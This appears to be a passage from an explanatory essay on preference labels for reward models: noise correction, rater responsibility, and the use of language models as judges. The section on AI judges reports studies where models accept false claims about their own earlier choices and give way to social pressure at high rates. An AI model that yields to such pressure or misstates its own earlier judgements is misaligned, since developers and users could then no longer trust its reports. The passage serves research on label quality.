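The correction is p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where p is the share of raters who prefer a reply, q is the share of recorded labels that favor it, and ε is the share of labels reversed by accident. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the direct reply and 10% of labels are reversed. The direct reply then receives 58% of the recorded labels, and the correction recovers the original 60%.

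Suppose the target is the evaluators' 60%, but all the labels come from choosers, who prefer the direct reply 45% of the time. The same correction gives (0.45 − 0.10)/0.80, or about 44%, which is further from the target. Random reversals pull a preference towards 50%, so the correction pushes it away from 50%. If a shift in responsibility has already put the wrong reply ahead, the correction slightly increases that reply's measured lead.

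Wu makes the same argument in general terms, citing several published methods of noise correction. Wu supports it with the finding that wrong labels do more damage when they fall on close pairs, but reports no test of those methods on labels with a responsibility effect. A method that lets the error rate vary between pairs would be more flexible. But if every label comes from a chooser, nothing in the labels shows that evaluators would have disagreed.

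Removing raters who disagree with the majority can also make the problem worse. If most labels come from choosers, this filter may exclude the evaluators whose judgements the developer wanted. Coyne argues that a company can reasonably exclude raters who disagree with it when their job is to apply its judgement, but not when they are supposed to represent a varied population.

Developers can look for a shift by comparing models trained on different labels. Wu found that a statistical test using five trained models per condition detected when even 10% of labels had been randomly swapped, although the swaps had barely changed pairwise accuracy. However, the test required comparison with models trained on the original labels. A developer could similarly train separate reward models on choosers' and evaluators' labels for the same pairs and compare their scores. This would take more computation,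 and it would show whether the scores differ but not which model to use.

### Keeping the care

Responsibility can make raters more careful as well as more cautious, and a developer may want to remove only the caution. Telling raters that their labels are anonymous and affect nobody might reduce their fear of criticism, but it might also make them stop reading closely.

Greater caution moves labels towards cautious replies, while greater care makes raters more likely to notice which reply is better. If a good reply leads by two points, a careful rater might prefer it with probability σ(2), or 88%. If the same lead counts half as much for a less attentive rater, the probability would be σ(1), or 73%. Because caution and care affect the labels differently, a statistical correction can estimate each group's reliability separately from how much weight it gives to caution. The developer could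 then remove the extra caution without copying the less careful group's mistakes.

A few pairs with known answers would help tell the effects apart. If choosers and evaluators are equally good at spotting a wrong date but disagree about the cough, their standards probably differ more than their attention. If choosers catch many more wrong dates, a developer should hesitate before replacing them with evaluators. Raters who catch easy factual errors may still read subtle medical advice carelessly, so the test pairs should resemble the material they normally judge.

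Another option is to keep raters answerable but choose carefully how, for instance by telling them in advance that a doctor whose opinions they don't know will ask about some of their labels. Research on justifying judgements supports this, but it did not use preference labels for AI outputs. Paying qualified reviewers would also be expensive.

### AI judges

Developers can also ask a language model to compare replies, which is cheaper than hiring people. A model has no job or health at stake, but its labels can still depend on whether it made an earlier selection.

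In the main experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. It then answered again after receiving advice that supposedly came from another model. The advice agreed with its first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Averaged across these conditions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible.

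The researchers then told Gemma that a different model had given the earlier answer. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, and the difference was not significant. The effect therefore depended on whether the prompt presented the answer as Gemma's own. Simple copying does not explain the effect, because Gemma usually changed wrong answers in a separate test that asked which of two numbers was even. The researchers replaced its correct answers with wrong ones, and Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers.

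The study used factual questions, so it doesn't show that an AI judge would give a higher score to a reply it had selected. If the same bias affects preference labels, the developer can ask for the score in a new conversation that contains no record of the selection, a simple remedy that isn't available with people. This requires some extra computation, because the model has to process the replies again, and the judge can't use any sound reasoning from its first comparison.

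Wu tested AI judges on preference labels by having fifteen language models each compare 200 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset and give reasons for their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to explain why. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

Some models depended on their written reasons to detect the false statements. When the earlier message contained only the choice, four models accepted significantly more false statements, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly all of them. Models were also more likely to accept a false statement when their original choice differed from the human label, which Wu treated as a sign of a weak preference.

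Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly identified the model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The 13 models with usable results gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. Wu excluded the other two models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement about their choice.

Neither study compared a model that had selected a reply with one evaluating another's selection of the same reply, so the results concern related biases. Newer models, whose rates may differ, have also replaced many of those tested. Still, the results show that AI judges are not neutral by default. A developer should keep earlier selections, users' opinions and the selector's identity out of the judge's prompt unless the target frame requires them.

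A developer who uses an AI judge to learn what people with coughs want still has to check the judge against those people's choices. If annotators are instead supposed to exercise authority on behalf of the public, Coyne's account implies that an AI can hardly replace them, since their labels count partly because of who gives them.

Giving a judge both written guidelines and examples of human labels may not determine which it follows when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang examined lotteries where a person's instructions predicted one choice and their past choices predicted another. Given both, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Two judges given the same guidelines and examples about the cough could therefore still favour different replies.
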